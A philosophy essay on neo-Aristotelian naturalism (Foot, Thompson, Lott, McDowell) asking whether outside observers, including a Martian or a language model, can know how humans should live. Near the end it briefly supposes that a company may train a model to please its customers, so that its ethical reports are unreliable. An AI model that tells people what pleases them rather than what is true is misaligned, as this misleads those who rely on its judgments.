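John Hacker-Wright defends Foot by separating her claims from biology altogether. He holds that judgments about life forms belong to the logic of thinking about organisms and do not compete with scientific explanations. If so, unpleasant discoveries about human evolution cannot refute them. Woodcock (2015), in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Indeterminacy Objection*, replies that this saves Foot's theory from being uninformed only by making it indeterminate. If findings about human aggression cannot count against "human beings are just", it is hard to see how findings about cooperation could count in its favour. Thrasymachus could write a rival natural history of human beings in sentences of the same logical form, and we could not tell from the form which account was correct.

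Lockhart and Lott would say that we choose between natural histories by seeing what part each feature plays in the life of the kind. This is a good answer for kidneys, but they leave ethics aside, and in the case of justice the two sides disagree about what that life is.

Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, sees a similar difficulty because one animal can belong to several kinds. We can regard a deer as a member of a biological kind whose work is to spread genes, or as a member of a species in Foot's sense, whose work is to survive and reproduce in its own characteristic way. Land thinks there is good reason to give Foot's kind priority, partly because living things can benefit from what their parts do. He is much less hopeful about finding out what is characteristic. Suppose a deer escapes its predators by camouflage when deer characteristically rely on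 speed. On Foot's view, its colouring helps it only by accident. But a trait that helps by accident could become widespread, and then an observer might be unable to tell it from a functional one. It is even harder to identify functional traits in human beings, because Foot denies that human ends stop at survival and reproduction, which leaves it unclear what a human trait has to contribute to.

### Would different observers agree?

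If we project life forms onto nature, observers with different minds might project different ones. A Martian embryologist with different interests from ours could treat a different course of development as proper, and neither she nor her human colleague would have missed a fact. She could still learn which standards humans use, but she would be learning about human thinking and nothing further about how humans should live. If life forms are real, careful observers should converge whatever their minds are like, and lasting disagreement would suggest that one of them lacked evidence or had misread it.

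Agreement supports realism only if the observers reached their views independently. If a Martian who had never met a human biologist worked out that sea otters need thick fur, its agreement with us would be independent evidence. A language model that gave the same answer would add little, because it learned from texts that already say this. For the same reason, the model's agreement with us that the trader should have returned the money would be weak evidence of a fact about human beings.

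## Do humans know their own form by observation?

Someone who grew up buying and selling in markets usually knows that a trader should return extra money. She did not learn this by comparing many traders, as the diver compared jellies. Thompson explains this by claiming that people know some things about the human life form without observing human beings. In *Apprehending Human Form*, he argues for this claim by attacking five assumptions he calls the empiricist propositions. He thinks they lie behind the complaint that Foot turns ethics into a branch of biology. If we could learn about the human life form only by observing it, a theory that ties ethics to that form would seem to make zoologists the authorities on right and wrong.

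Thompson opposes each proposition with one of his own. In these, an a priori concept is one that we do not get from experience.

| Subject | Empiricist proposition | Thompson's proposition |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of a life form | We get it from experience. | It is a priori, and perhaps belongs to logic. |
| Concepts of particular life forms, such as "white oak" or "human" | They all come from experience. | "Human", as human beings have it, is a priori. |
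| Thoughts about a single organism | They all depend on observation. | A mature human being typically has a way of thinking about one organism that does not. |
| Facts about a single organism | We can know them only through observation. | People sometimes know such facts about one organism without observing it. |
| General facts about a life form | We can know them only through observation. | Human beings characteristically know some of these facts about the human form without observing its members. |

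Four of the five empiricist propositions are claims that something is always or only the case, so a single counterexample is enough to refute any of them. Accordingly, Thompson aims only to remove an objection to theories like Foot's. He says he is not offering a positive argument for them.

### "I" and "human"

The diver's five forms of judgment fit turnips, slime moulds and tarantulas, though these look and behave nothing like one another. The same forms would even fit organisms that had evolved under different laws of physics. This suggests to Thompson that we bring the idea of a life form to what we observe. His main argument is that we already need this idea to recognise anything as alive, so we could not have learned it from observation. For instance, a young sparrow's wings are wings because of how sparrows live, even if a predator eats the bird before it flies.

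Shortt's dissertation *Practical Beauty* (2018), which follows Thompson closely, compares the idea of a life form with the logical notions of an object and of what we say about it. A child who says that the ball is red has mastered both notions without being taught logic. If Shortt and Thompson are right, the idea of a life form gives humans no advantage over Martians, since any creature that can think about living things must have it. The argument that humans have privileged knowledge of their own form starts instead from their use of the word "I".

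To think about another organism, I need to have seen it, found its footprints or heard of it, but I can think about myself without any such information. "I" refers to whoever uses it, so a man who wakes in complete darkness with no memory can think "I am cold" and be thinking about the right organism.

Anyone who can think "I" and has the idea of a life form can also think of "my life form". This phrase has no empirical content, but for a human thinker it refers to the human life form, even if the thinker has never observed that humans have 32 teeth. Thompson argues that the phrase cannot turn out to be empty, like "the present King of France", because thinking is something living things do, so nobody could think of "my life form" without having one. If he is wrong about that, a language model could perhaps use the phrase and refer to nothing.

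"Human" is a word that children learn, unlike the philosopher's phrase "my life form", but Thompson suggests that it too works much as "I" does. Just as "I" refers to the thinker of the thought in which it occurs, "human", he proposes, refers to the life form that shows itself in the thought, so he calls it the "'first life form' concept". A Martian might have the same concept but would use it to think about Martians, just as it would use "I" to think about itself. "Twin humans", the creatures of philosophers' stories who are exactly like us but arose independently on another planet, would likewise use it to think about their own life form, which Thompson counts as different from ours.

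The proposal does not fit everything we do with the word "human". A Martian who learned English could say "humans have 32 teeth" and be talking about us, but it could not use "I" to talk about one of us. Thompson would have to say that the Martian attaches a different concept to the word, one that it got by observation. His argument does not need this claim, since "my life form" already gives each of us a way to think about the human form without observing it. But Thompson allows that a thinker with this concept might know very little about her life form, and might even doubt that anyone else shares it.

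### Taking the camera upstairs

Thompson then turns to knowledge, starting with what people know about themselves. People can know that they are hungry or in pain without observing themselves. He finds action more interesting and takes his account of it from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

Suppose Thompson gets up from the kitchen table and tells you he is taking the camera upstairs to put it away. He could be wrong, for instance if he is confused and the house has no upper floor. But ordinarily what he says is true, and he knows it. He can't have learned it by observing his own movements, because so far he has only stood up, and a man who stands up could be about to do many things.

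Anscombe called this practical knowledge. Her best-known illustration is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, but if the man's list doesn't match because he picked up the wrong thing, the mistake is in what he did. Like the shopping list, an agent's knowledge of her action guides the action, whereas an observer's knowledge has to match it.

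Once Thompson reaches the stairs, you can see what he is doing. You then know by looking the same fact that he knows by acting. In his words, there are "two forms of knowledge, but not two things known".

Some philosophers think that an agent knows in this special way only what she intends or is trying to do, and must use her senses to know that she is succeeding. Shortt thinks his account could accommodate this view with small changes. The view would not help the empiricist either, because trying to do something, like being in pain, is also a fact about a particular organism.

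### From my pain to human pain

The next step takes Thompson from one individual to the kind, and he does argue for it. In the case of pain, the argument goes as follows:

1. I know, without observing myself, that I am in pain.
2. Pain is not something that could occur in a single individual whose life form had no place for it.
3. So the life form I have is one with a capacity for pain.

Thompson compares pain with long division, which nobody can do without knowing a method of calculation. A small scar on the forehead is different, because one person can have a scar without anything following about human beings in general. Thompson thinks hunger, thought and intentional action are like pain in this respect, so each of us can reach a few general truths about the human form by reflecting on our own case. The Martian reaches the same truths with its telescope, so here too there are two forms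 of knowledge of the same thing.

It is sometimes hard to tell which of one's states are like pain and which are like a scar. Some people see colours when they hear music. Such a person knows this without observing herself, but she would be wrong to infer that human beings do the same. Thompson could answer that her experience is an unusual exercise of powers that belong to the human form. That seems right, but she has to find out about other people to learn that it is unusual. By reflecting on her own case, she can learn that her life form allows experiences of this general type, but not which of her particular experiences are characteristic of it.

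This limit matters for ethics. A man who feels no inclination to repay his debts may know this about himself as directly as he knows that he is hungry. From this he can infer that his life form has the capacity to want things and act on reasons, but he cannot tell whether his indifference is sound or defective.

### From capacities to norms

We know some of our own states and actions without observation, and we know some of the powers of our kind by reflection. Thompson asks what can be said against the idea that we also have practical knowledge of norms that apply to us as human beings, rather than arguing for it. He claims only to have made an opening for this idea, "however narrow it may be", and says that developing it properly would take another essay or a treatise.

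On this suggestion, knowing that one should keep promises would resemble knowing that one is taking a camera upstairs. The man's thought about the camera guides his steps and is part of what makes them the act of taking it upstairs. Likewise, people's understanding that promises bind them guides what they do and is part of what makes promises binding in human life. By contrast, the umbrella jelly would have 144 tentacles whether or not anyone knew it.

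If the parallel held completely, the Martian could learn how humans should live in the same way it learned that they feel pain, and its knowledge would differ from ours only in its source. This would satisfy Frey's demand that a non-human could in principle know the facts of ethics. But observation seems to reveal less about norms than about actions and capacities. You can check what Thompson said about the camera by following him up the stairs, and the Martian can see people wince and carry out plans. When it watches the two traders, nothing it sees settles the question about norms in the way the camera's arrival upstairs confirms what Thompson said.

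The Martian could also ask people. You knew about the camera before Thompson reached the stairs because he told you, and you had good reason to believe him because people are usually right about what they are doing. Many people will tell the Martian that the trader should have returned the money. But nobody is as authoritative about how humans should live as about what they themselves are doing. Foot and Thrasymachus are both human and both confident, yet they disagree. To choose between them, the Martian would need the practical judgment that, on Thompson's view, humans get from upbringing and reflection. So even if there is a single fact for humans and the Martian to know, Thompson has not shown that the Martian has its own way of knowing it.

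There is also a gap in the account of the human case. Ometto, in *Ethical Naturalism and the Guise of the Good*, at first finds Thompson's suggestion convincing, but then doubts that anyone has explained how it works. He grants that an agent's own understanding makes her movements the action they are, but he finds no explanation of how a person's commitment to justice could consist in knowledge of her life form. In one of his examples, a rabbit heads for a carrot because that is what rabbits do, but the rabbit doesn't know this, and only an observer can explain its behaviour in this way. Suppose a woman likewise keeps her promises because human beings characteristically do. If all she knows is that promises are to be kept, she seems no better placed than the rabbit to say what this has to do with her kind.

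Shortt finds a related gap using an example from the philosopher John McDowell. A wolf acquires the power of reason and wonders whether to help with the hunt or just eat what the others catch. It knows that wolves hunt in packs, but it can't deduce from this what it should do, any more than we can deduce from "human beings have 32 teeth" how many teeth a particular hockey player has. Shortt points out that the deduction would still fail if the wolf knew without observation that wolves hunt in packs. He concludes that knowledge of the human form must enter moral thought other than as a premise. He compares it to knowledge of a language, which a competent speaker shows in how she speaks. A virtuous person likewise shows her grasp of what is good in what she chooses.

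Rödl (2024), in *Non-Natural Goodness*, accepts that people have practical knowledge of the good but denies that what they know is a kind of natural goodness. In his view, human life goes beyond natural life even though humans eat, breed and die, just as the laws of chemistry do not explain what a cell is doing when it divides even though chemical reactions take place. He holds that the good we know in acting is justice and love. Thompson shows that some of our knowledge does not come from observation. His argument does not rule out Rödl's view, because knowledge of how to live could be of this kind without being about a life form.

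### Virtue as knowledge of human form

Lott tries to supply the step that Thompson posed as a question. In his contribution to the *MacIntyre Conference Proceedings* (Lutz, Lott et al., 2009), he argues that we come to know what the human being is by learning how to act. He starts from what Anscombe called connatural knowledge, the knowledge of right action that comes from having a virtue.

Lott compares two people who each owe Sam money. The just debtor pays because she thinks that she owes the money, that it is due and that she has the means to pay. The clever debtor pays because he thinks that people count non-payment as unjust and shun the unjust, and he would rather not be shunned. Both know that paying is just, but she knows it by seeing the debt as a reason to pay, while he knows how people use the word "just". Lott adds that an alien anthropologist could gain the clever debtor's kind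 of knowledge by watching how humans talk and react.

Lott argues that the just debtor knows something about the human form because she knows what she ought to do. On his argument, the virtues are excellences of human beings as such, rather than of Americans or of people with certain tastes. So she knows how a human being should act, and this is knowledge of the human good. But the premise that the virtues are human excellences is Foot's own thesis, and Thrasymachus would reject it. Lott therefore shows what virtuous people know if Foot is right, but he cannot use their knowledge as independent evidence that she is.

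The just debtor was thinking only about Sam and the money, so one could also ask whether she knows anything about *human beings*. Lott (2012), in *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form*, compares her knowledge to a craftsperson's know-how. A potter may be able to tell when clay is ready without being able to state a rule about clay, and the just debtor's understanding may likewise lie in how she reasons and acts. Lott uses the comparison to answer critics who say that research on human behaviour makes it naive to call justice naturally good. He thinks they wrongly assume that our knowledge of goodness in action must come from the natural sciences, when it belongs to the practically wise person.

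Understanding the human good is also part of human life. Lott points out that if every human being were taught what oaks need to flourish, someone who missed the lessons would not be a defective human being, but someone with no grasp at all of the human good would be. Oaks need no conception of what is good for oaks. McDowell had argued similarly in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that we grasp right conduct "from the inside out", through the idea of a virtuous person.

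Bruce Ballard, who replied to Lott at the conference, asked whether the clever person could know the human form too. A novelist without much virtue may describe good people in finer detail than they could. Ballard suggested on Lott's behalf that the clever person would have no concept of justice to use if nobody had ever acted justly, and that he may have to watch just people to learn what they do. But these answers show only that he depends on other people's virtue. A historian depends on witnesses and can still know what happened. Ballard also suggested that someone with long experience of a practice notices subtleties that even the sharpest spectator would miss. That is plausible, but it makes the insider's advantage a matter of degree.

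The Martian's position also differs from the clever debtor's. The debtor is human, so on Foot's view his failure to treat the debt as a reason is a defect in him. The Martian owes Sam nothing and may belong to a kind for which debts are not reasons. It might conclude that a debt gives a human being a reason to pay, and remain unmoved without any defect. Lott's comparison of the two debtors does not show that the Martian could not reach this conclusion. He says an alien could learn by observation which acts people *call* just, but it would need to know more than this to tell that human beings should do them.

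### People who share the form and get it wrong

If human beings know from within how they should live, it is hard to see why so many have been so badly mistaken. Slave owners and Thrasymachus had the human life form, and whole societies have raised their children to regard cruelty as normal.

Thompson answers that this knowledge is characteristic of human beings in the same sense as having 32 teeth. Individuals often lack some of it, as they often lack some teeth, or they have it and fail to act on it. Thompson also argues that the bloodshed in human history does not disprove the claim that justice belongs by nature to human practical understanding, just as the early deaths of most umbrella jellies do not disprove the diver's account of their life cycle.

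This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that counting wrongdoers could refute Foot. It is much less help to someone who wonders whether she herself lacks moral knowledge. Someone who has lost a tooth can feel the gap, and a dentist can confirm it by looking. Thrasymachus lacks a sense of justice but doesn't notice the lack, since he has a different conviction that seems to him like insight. Thompson's own examples of knowledge from within raise this problem less, because a man who sets off to go upstairs in a house with only one floor soon discovers his mistake.

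In *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist*, Frey worries that if we learn our own nature by acquiring the virtues, a person who grew up under unjust laws seems doomed to remain ignorant of it. It would also be hard to blame him for what he did in ignorance, yet Foot wants to say that people are responsible for their vices. Thompson remarks that some people have the knowledge but do not act on it. This would let Thompson blame those people, but the remark does not apply to someone who never had the knowledge.

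Schwartz (2017) argues that human beings are not in a position to construct a reasonably comprehensive account of human nature, so Foot's theory cannot provide a useful framework for moral disputes. Thompson and Lott could reply that nobody needs a comprehensive account to know that she should pay Sam, just as nobody needs a complete grammar to speak. This reply works as long as people agree, but when they disagree, each side needs some reason to think that its own understanding is the sound one.

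Thompson is aware of this. He describes the quarrel with Callicles as partly a dispute over which ways of raising children damage them and which give them a sound understanding. Callicles thought that lessons in justice put a spell on the young. Thompson hopes that his own understanding has developed well, "improbably enough", so that passing it on will not turn his daughter into "a practical bonsai". But a father who agreed with Callicles could hope the same about what he taught his daughter, and he too would be relying on what his upbringing had taught him.

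## Can a thinker belong to no life form?

Thrasymachus and the Martian can be wrong about how humans should live, but a language model may not even be capable of being wrong. Thompson holds that thought and speech are "phenomena of life if anything is", and that we cannot identify a process of life without thinking of the creature as having some life form. If he is right, whatever thinks has a life form, so a language model, which has none, does not think. When it prints "the trader should return the money", it isn't judging that he should. If it printed the opposite, it would not be mistaken about human beings, just as a signpost turned by the wind has no false belief about where the village is.

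The Martian might overcome its ignorance by staying longer among people, but if the model cannot judge at all, more text would not help it. It would not be an inquirer, though people could still learn from it as they learn from a library.

Thompson's remark needs an argument. Every thinker people had met before computers was alive, but so was every flyer until people built aircraft. An aeroplane really does fly, although it has no life form. But a furnace does not really eat coal, because eating is part of how a living thing keeps itself going. For Thompson to be right, thinking must be like eating in this respect, not like flying.

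### Goals, common sense and a good of one's own

William Hasselberger and Micah Lott, the defender of Foot, have written several papers giving reasons for connecting intelligence with life. In *Where lies the grail?* (2023), they distinguish completing a task efficiently, which takes only the skill to reach a result that counts as success, from engaging in an activity intelligently, which takes judgment about when, where and why to do it at all. They imagine a man who keeps making excellent omelettes while his house burns down. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go better than any human, would also keep playing while the building housing its servers burned.

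AI researchers often treat common sense as knowledge of how objects and people behave. The cook may have plenty of this knowledge and be able to predict exactly how the fire will spread, but he lacks a sense of what matters. Hasselberger and Lott therefore conclude that common sense is continuous with practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do in particular situations. They also conclude that nobody could first build a machine with human-level intelligence and then add values to it, because such intelligence already involves taking some things to be good and others bad.

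*Why AGI could not be (just) a tool* (2024) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose intelligence is as general as a human being's, would be able to lead its own life, with its own purposes, and so could not be merely a tool. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) compare a car with a camel to explain why the camel has a good of its own and a mere tool does not. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But we can't understand why a car has its parts without knowing what people want cars for, whereas a vet can understand a camel's heart and legs without giving the camel any purpose outside its own life.

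Together the papers suggest an argument that thinking requires life, at least for thinking about what to do:

1. General intelligence includes judging what is worth doing.
2. Whatever judges this has goals of its own.
3. Only something with a good of its own can have goals of its own.
4. Only living things have a good of their own.

Lott and Hasselberger do not assert all four. They say that current AI systems have no good of their own, but they leave open whether something other than an organism, such as a society, might have one. They also do not claim that AGI is impossible.

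The first premise is plausible, but it is less clear that machines fail to meet its requirement. Hasselberger and Lott say that a machine's material and inner workings do not matter if it can show the same practical intelligence as a person. AlphaZero could do nothing about a fire, but a current language model, told that the kitchen is burning, will tell the cook to leave the omelette and get out. Although this case is easy, a critic now has to find harder ones where the model's judgment fails or explain why good answers are not enough.

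The second premise is doubtful for anyone who judges on another's behalf. A careers adviser can tell that a client should turn down a job even if the job would serve none of the adviser's own goals. She does have goals, and living with them probably taught her to give good advice, but it doesn't follow that nothing could learn this another way. An outside observer of human life is in the adviser's position, because it is trying to find out how humans should live rather than live as a human.

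Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, supports the third premise with an argument from biology. Living systems manufacture themselves, and he argues that this enables them to set their own goals, which algorithms cannot do. A camel dies if it stops feeding, so it is easy to see how feeding benefits the camel. This is a good account of how organisms come to have goals, but establishing the premise would also require showing that goals cannot arise in any other way.

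One could also look for the good of a chatbot in the character it plays. Lott and Hasselberger answer with an imagined program called Lamentbot, which plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made the character cheerful, the character would be doing better, but the program would be broken. They argue that the character is also a tool, since its makers gave it its traits to suit the therapists. The point holds for Lamentbot, but something can be made for a purpose and still have a good of its own. Lott and Hasselberger themselves note that this is true of dogs, which people breed to be gentle companions.

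The fourth premise depends on what counts as living. The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* describes robots that travel to the asteroid belt, build colonies from local materials, and over some decades evolve beyond anything their programmers expected. The essay compares them to an ant colony, which can thrive or fail to. If such robots would be alive, the premise can stand, but an AI could acquire a life form. If they would not be alive and could still thrive, the premise is false. In either case, they would be no closer to human life. Their norms might concern ore and spare parts, and they would have as much to learn about promises as the Martian does.

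### Practical wisdom without rules

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, reach a similar conclusion without mentioning life. Aristotle distinguished natural virtue, or good habits of feeling and response, from full virtue, which also includes practical wisdom. Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that a machine could learn to behave as if it had natural virtue, perhaps from a large collection of praiseworthy decisions. They call this "nice teenager level" morality. A nice teenager wants to do the right thing and usually does, but may not know what to do when being honest would be unkind.

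They think a machine could get no further, because practical wisdom does not consist in following rules or generalising from past cases, and everything a machine does comes either from rules or from a probability distribution over its training examples. Circumstances, in their view, vary endlessly, and the wise person knows when to break a rule. One of their examples is Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow 19 rules but that could not resolve conflicts between them.

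Many philosophers would accept the first reason. The second rests on a confusion between how a system works and how it reasons. The cells in a wise woman's brain may behave in perfectly regular ways, but it doesn't follow that she decides by applying a rule. Similarly, a computer may follow its program exactly even if the program contains no rule about when to be kind and when to be honest. Groff and Symons would resist the comparison, since they hold that anyone who believes in practical wisdom must believe in powers that do not reduce to regular sequences of events. But then the argument about machines depends on this view of nature, which also has to be true of human brains.

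Their claim that machine learning systems can weigh conflicting values only arbitrarily is easier to test. One can give a later model many conflicts between honesty and kindness, change the details, and see whether its answers change when they should. Even if it did no better than a nice teenager, it would still get a lot right, since most teenagers know that the trader should give the money back.

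### Thought at second hand

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by what it does. On their view, the belief that it is raining is a state that rain tends to cause and that leads, for example, to taking an umbrella. This definition doesn't mention life. Thompson could reply that what a state does depends on the life form, just as what cell division does depends on the life form. That reply is persuasive for hunger, but much less so for inference. If all whales are mammals and Moby is a whale, it follows that Moby is a mammal, whatever the life form of the thinker who draws the conclusion.

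Artefacts also have functions, and can therefore fail, without being alive. A smoke alarm that sounds when there is no smoke has gone wrong. Its makers set the standard, but it is still a standard, and a language model's answer about the trader can be wrong by a similar one. If so, the comparison with a signpost establishes less than it seemed to. A turned signpost has no beliefs, but it still points the wrong way, and a traveller trying to reach the village cares mainly about where it points.

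A third reply is to concede that thought began with living things. A spider's web isn't alive, but it belongs in any account of how spiders live. A language model's sentences might similarly belong to human life, since living speakers gave the words their meaning. The model would then take part in human thought indirectly.

A recent result in mathematics raises difficulties for every side of this debate. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There is a quick way to calculate the determinant of a large table. The proofs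 establish that, for ordinary numbers, there is no comparable shortcut for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step.

Someone who thinks that thought requires life could say that the AI systems did not think, and that thinking began when a mathematician read the proofs. But Lean, which has no life form either, can confirm that the steps follow before anyone reads them. On this view, then, a new and correct argument can exist and be checked without anybody thinking it. This position is consistent, and people already say something like it about calculators. But if a system that never judges can produce truths that mathematicians had failed to find for more than forty years, then its inability to judge is no reason to expect it to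 produce falsehoods about human life.

The same case is a problem for the second-hand account. The systems learned mathematics from human writing, but they could not have been repeating these proofs, because no human had thought of them. Human mathematicians also learn from other people's writing, and we still credit them with their own discoveries.

Hasselberger and Lott have the best answer. Proving a stated theorem, like winning at Go, is a task with a precise test of success, and it need not involve any sense of what is worth doing. The proofs therefore don't refute their claim about practical intelligence. Their answer doesn't defend Thompson's broader claim, because they set theoretical reasoning aside. But it does show why success in mathematics is weak evidence of insight into ethics, where we have no counterpart of Lean to check whether the trader should return the money.

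### Who is bound by human norms?

An observer might know a norm without having any reason to follow it. In what he calls the membership objection, Woodcock asks whom human norms bind. The objection rests on three kinds of case.

The first case is a mutant ancestor of ours that was more sympathetic than was then characteristic of its kind. There must have been such an animal at some point, and it seems wrong to call it defective for a trait we now count as good. Woodcock thinks Foot's defenders can answer by revising their conception of the life form, as long as population statistics do not determine that conception. The second case is an alien that reasons as we do. If Foot's defenders say that human norms bind the alien because it is rational, they have adopted Kant's ethics, and the human species no longer matters to the theory. A better answer is that each species has its own norms of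 practical reason.

In the third case, these answers create a problem for Foot's defenders. Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981), believes that he is no longer a man but is becoming the Great Red Dragon of William Blake's painting, a being to whom his victims are like slugs. A Kantian can tell him that norms bind him because he reasons, whatever he is. According to Woodcock, Foot's defenders cannot say this, and they cannot appeal to his human genes and anatomy either, since they have denied that biology settles the norms. Dolarhyde therefore seems able to excuse himself from human norms by reinterpreting what he is. Foot's defenders could accept that the norms bind only those who identify as human, but Foot wanted to be able to say more than that to a Nazi.

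The objection is weaker than it looks, because which life form someone has is a separate question from what its norms are. Dolarhyde's parents and organs are excellent evidence that he is human, even if no organ shows that he should not kill. Believing otherwise would not change what he is, just as a man who believes he is made of glass is still made of flesh. Woodcock has a stronger case if we make the norms of our life form ourselves, as he takes Foot's defenders to hold, but the jellyfish diver's discoveries count against that view.

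A Martian need not treat the fact that humans should keep promises as a reason to keep its own, just as it need not treat Sam's debt as a reason to pay. It may have other reasons, for instance if it wants people's help or if its own kind has a norm of dealing fairly with strangers. An AI with no life form has no norms of natural goodness at all. People could still judge it good or bad for the purpose they built it for, and they could say that it was bad for them, as Hacker-Wright said of the missile. But if it were cruel, Foot's theory would not count the cruelty as a natural defect in it.

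None of this makes either of them a poor observer. The diver can study a species that should have tentacles without needing any. Being free of a norm can even help. The Martian, unlike the trader who kept the money, has no wish to believe that the trader was entitled to it. But an observer's reports may be unreliable, because a Martian's kind may have no norm against misleading strangers, and a company may train a model to please its customers. Anyone who consults them should first ask about cases where the answer is already clear, much as one tests a new thermometer in melting ice.

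## Can virtue be justified from outside?

Clear cases are useful for testing an observer only if we are right about them. Most people would say it is clear that the trader should return the extra money, but Thrasymachus would not. To answer him without assuming what he denies, we would need to justify virtue from outside, starting from facts about human beings that he already accepts. John McDowell argues in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995) that no such facts can justify virtue.

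The title of McDowell's essay contrasts Foot's naturalism with his own. In *The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, Clewell (2011) says that McDowell reads Foot as resting ethics on scientific facts that hold whether or not anyone understands them, while his own version starts from the perspective of a practically wise person. McDowell wrote the essay before *Natural Goodness* came out, but in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons*, Hendley (2009) thinks it still applies to the book because Foot's basic position did not change.

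### The wolf that acquires reason

This essay introduced the example of a wolf that acquires reason and wonders why it should help with the hunt. Before it could reason, the wolf hunted with the pack because that is how wolves live. Foot's theory already counts a free-riding wolf as defective, as Levy notes, even if it never suffers for it. But the wolf can now imagine lying in the grass while the others run down an elk, then turning up in time to eat.

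A zoologist might tell the wolf that wolves hunt in packs and need to, but the wolf can't deduce from this what it should do. McDowell thinks there is also a deeper difficulty. A creature that can consider alternatives can step back from any impulse and ask whether to act on it, so even if every wolf had always joined the hunt, what comes naturally to wolves would be just one more fact for this wolf to weigh.

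Foot could answer that the wolf in the grass is defective, but the wolf could agree and still stay where it was. Hlobil and Nieswandt report a version of this objection in *Foot Without Achilles' Heel*. Someone can coherently say that a batch of land mines is defective and that it should be defective. Why, then, should a human being or a wolf meet the standard of its kind?

Foot held that at a certain point this question makes no sense. Voorhoeve explains in *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009) that Foot came to see acting on moral reasons as part of practical rationality. To ask why one should do what it is rational to do is "to ask for a reason where reasons must a priori come to an end". That is a good reply to someone who admits that justice is part of reasoning well but still wants a further reason to be just. It doesn't help the wolf, whose ancestors did not reason, because their natural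 history describes how wolves hunt and breed but not how a wolf reasons well.

According to Longworth's *Review of Reason in Nature* (2023), the central idea in McDowell's work is that reason transforms human life, although human beings remain animals. If that is right, we cannot treat reason as an extra organ and infer its proper use from the rest of the body.

The wolf, though, is an insider. It has hunted with the pack for years and knows more about wolf life than the zoologist does, yet it can't answer its own question from what it knows about wolves. The example therefore counts against natural history as evidence, no matter who has it. A Martian who knew everything about human bodies and habits would be stuck at the same point as a human who knew only those things.

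### Second nature

Suppose several wolves acquired reason and raised cubs together. They might scold a cub that ate without having joined the hunt, and explain to it what it had done to the others. In time the cub would come to see a tired packmate as a reason to run harder. McDowell uses the term "second nature" for the habits of perceiving and responding to reasons that such an upbringing adds to what a creature is born with. He takes the idea from Aristotle, who thought that people become just by practising just acts until they see the point of them.

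Second nature differs from conditioning because the well-brought-up person knows why she is acting. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell contrasts a kind person with a lioness defending her cubs, whose behaviour we call courageous only loosely. The kind person sees that the situation calls for a certain response, and that is her reason for giving it. McDowell counts this reliable sensitivity as knowledge. On his view, the just debtor has learned to see the debt itself as a reason to pay Sam, so facts about what humans need are not what first gives her a reason.

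Biological facts still matter in two ways. Our innate nature limits the kinds of upbringing that can work, and a reflective person takes facts about that nature into account. If wolves could reason and were deciding whether a lame member of the pack should hunt, they would need to know how far it could run, which an outside observer could tell them. They would then have to draw on their second nature to judge whether the distance was too much to ask.

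But every upbringing produces some second nature, including Thrasymachus's. *Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* argues that McDowell uses the term sometimes for practical wisdom and sometimes for a particular ethical outlook, such as the one a society hands down to its children. The paper holds that practical wisdom stays the same while outlooks vary, and that it can guide people through the collapse of an outlook. This view makes it easier to understand how someone could outgrow a bad upbringing, but it doesn't give her, or a Martian watching her, a way to tell which of her convictions are wisdom and which are local habit.

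### Rebuilding the ship at sea

McDowell answers that a person can examine her convictions, but never all at once. He borrows an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people trying to improve their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, with no dry dock where they could start again from the keel. The sailors can replace any plank as long as they stand on others while they do it.

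A trader might believe that cheating neighbours is wrong but that overcharging strangers is fair. One day she is a stranger in another town and resents being overcharged. She looks for a difference between herself and the strangers at her own stall, finds none she can defend, and gives up the second belief. She relies on her other beliefs about fairness throughout. After enough revisions of this kind, a person or a society might have replaced all their original ethical beliefs.

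Thrasymachus can also revise his outlook from within, as Neurath's sailors repair their ship at sea, and the result may hold together just as well. Hendley thinks this leaves McDowell with a problem, because people can also criticise the rules of a game from within. In the 2009 Super Bowl, a Pittsburgh player intercepted the ball, and an Arizona player ran most of the length of the field out of bounds to catch and tackle him. The rules allowed this, and Hendley describes the Pittsburgh fans' complaints about them as criticism in Neurath's style. But people could have played football differently or not at all. If ethics is more than a practice of this kind, something has to distinguish it from football, and Hendley argues that McDowell needs something like Foot's facts about human life to do so. Clewell is more pessimistic, and thinks McDowell's account leaves ethics too unstable to count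 as a form of moral realism.

Hendley's suggestion seems better. People who gave up football would lose only football, but a society that gave up promises would lose much of what its members need from one another. Facts like this can show that ethics has a subject matter outside our conventions, even if they don't provide a proof that would persuade Thrasymachus.

### Hursthouse's four ends

Rosalind Hursthouse, another philosopher in Foot's tradition, tries to say what the repairs should aim at. Settegast explains in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends* that her scheme in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) begins with plants and works up to more complex organisms. We judge a plant's parts and processes by whether they serve two ends, its own survival and the continuance of its species. Animals that can feel have a third end, the enjoyment and freedom from pain characteristic of their kind. Social animals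 have a fourth, the good functioning of the group, and a group functions well if living in it promotes the other three ends. In the more complex animals, we judge behaviour, emotions and desires as well as organs.

These ends constrain one another. A wolf that avoided every dangerous hunt might live longer, but it would do badly by the pack. A sound wolf has the teeth, fears and habits that serve all four ends together.

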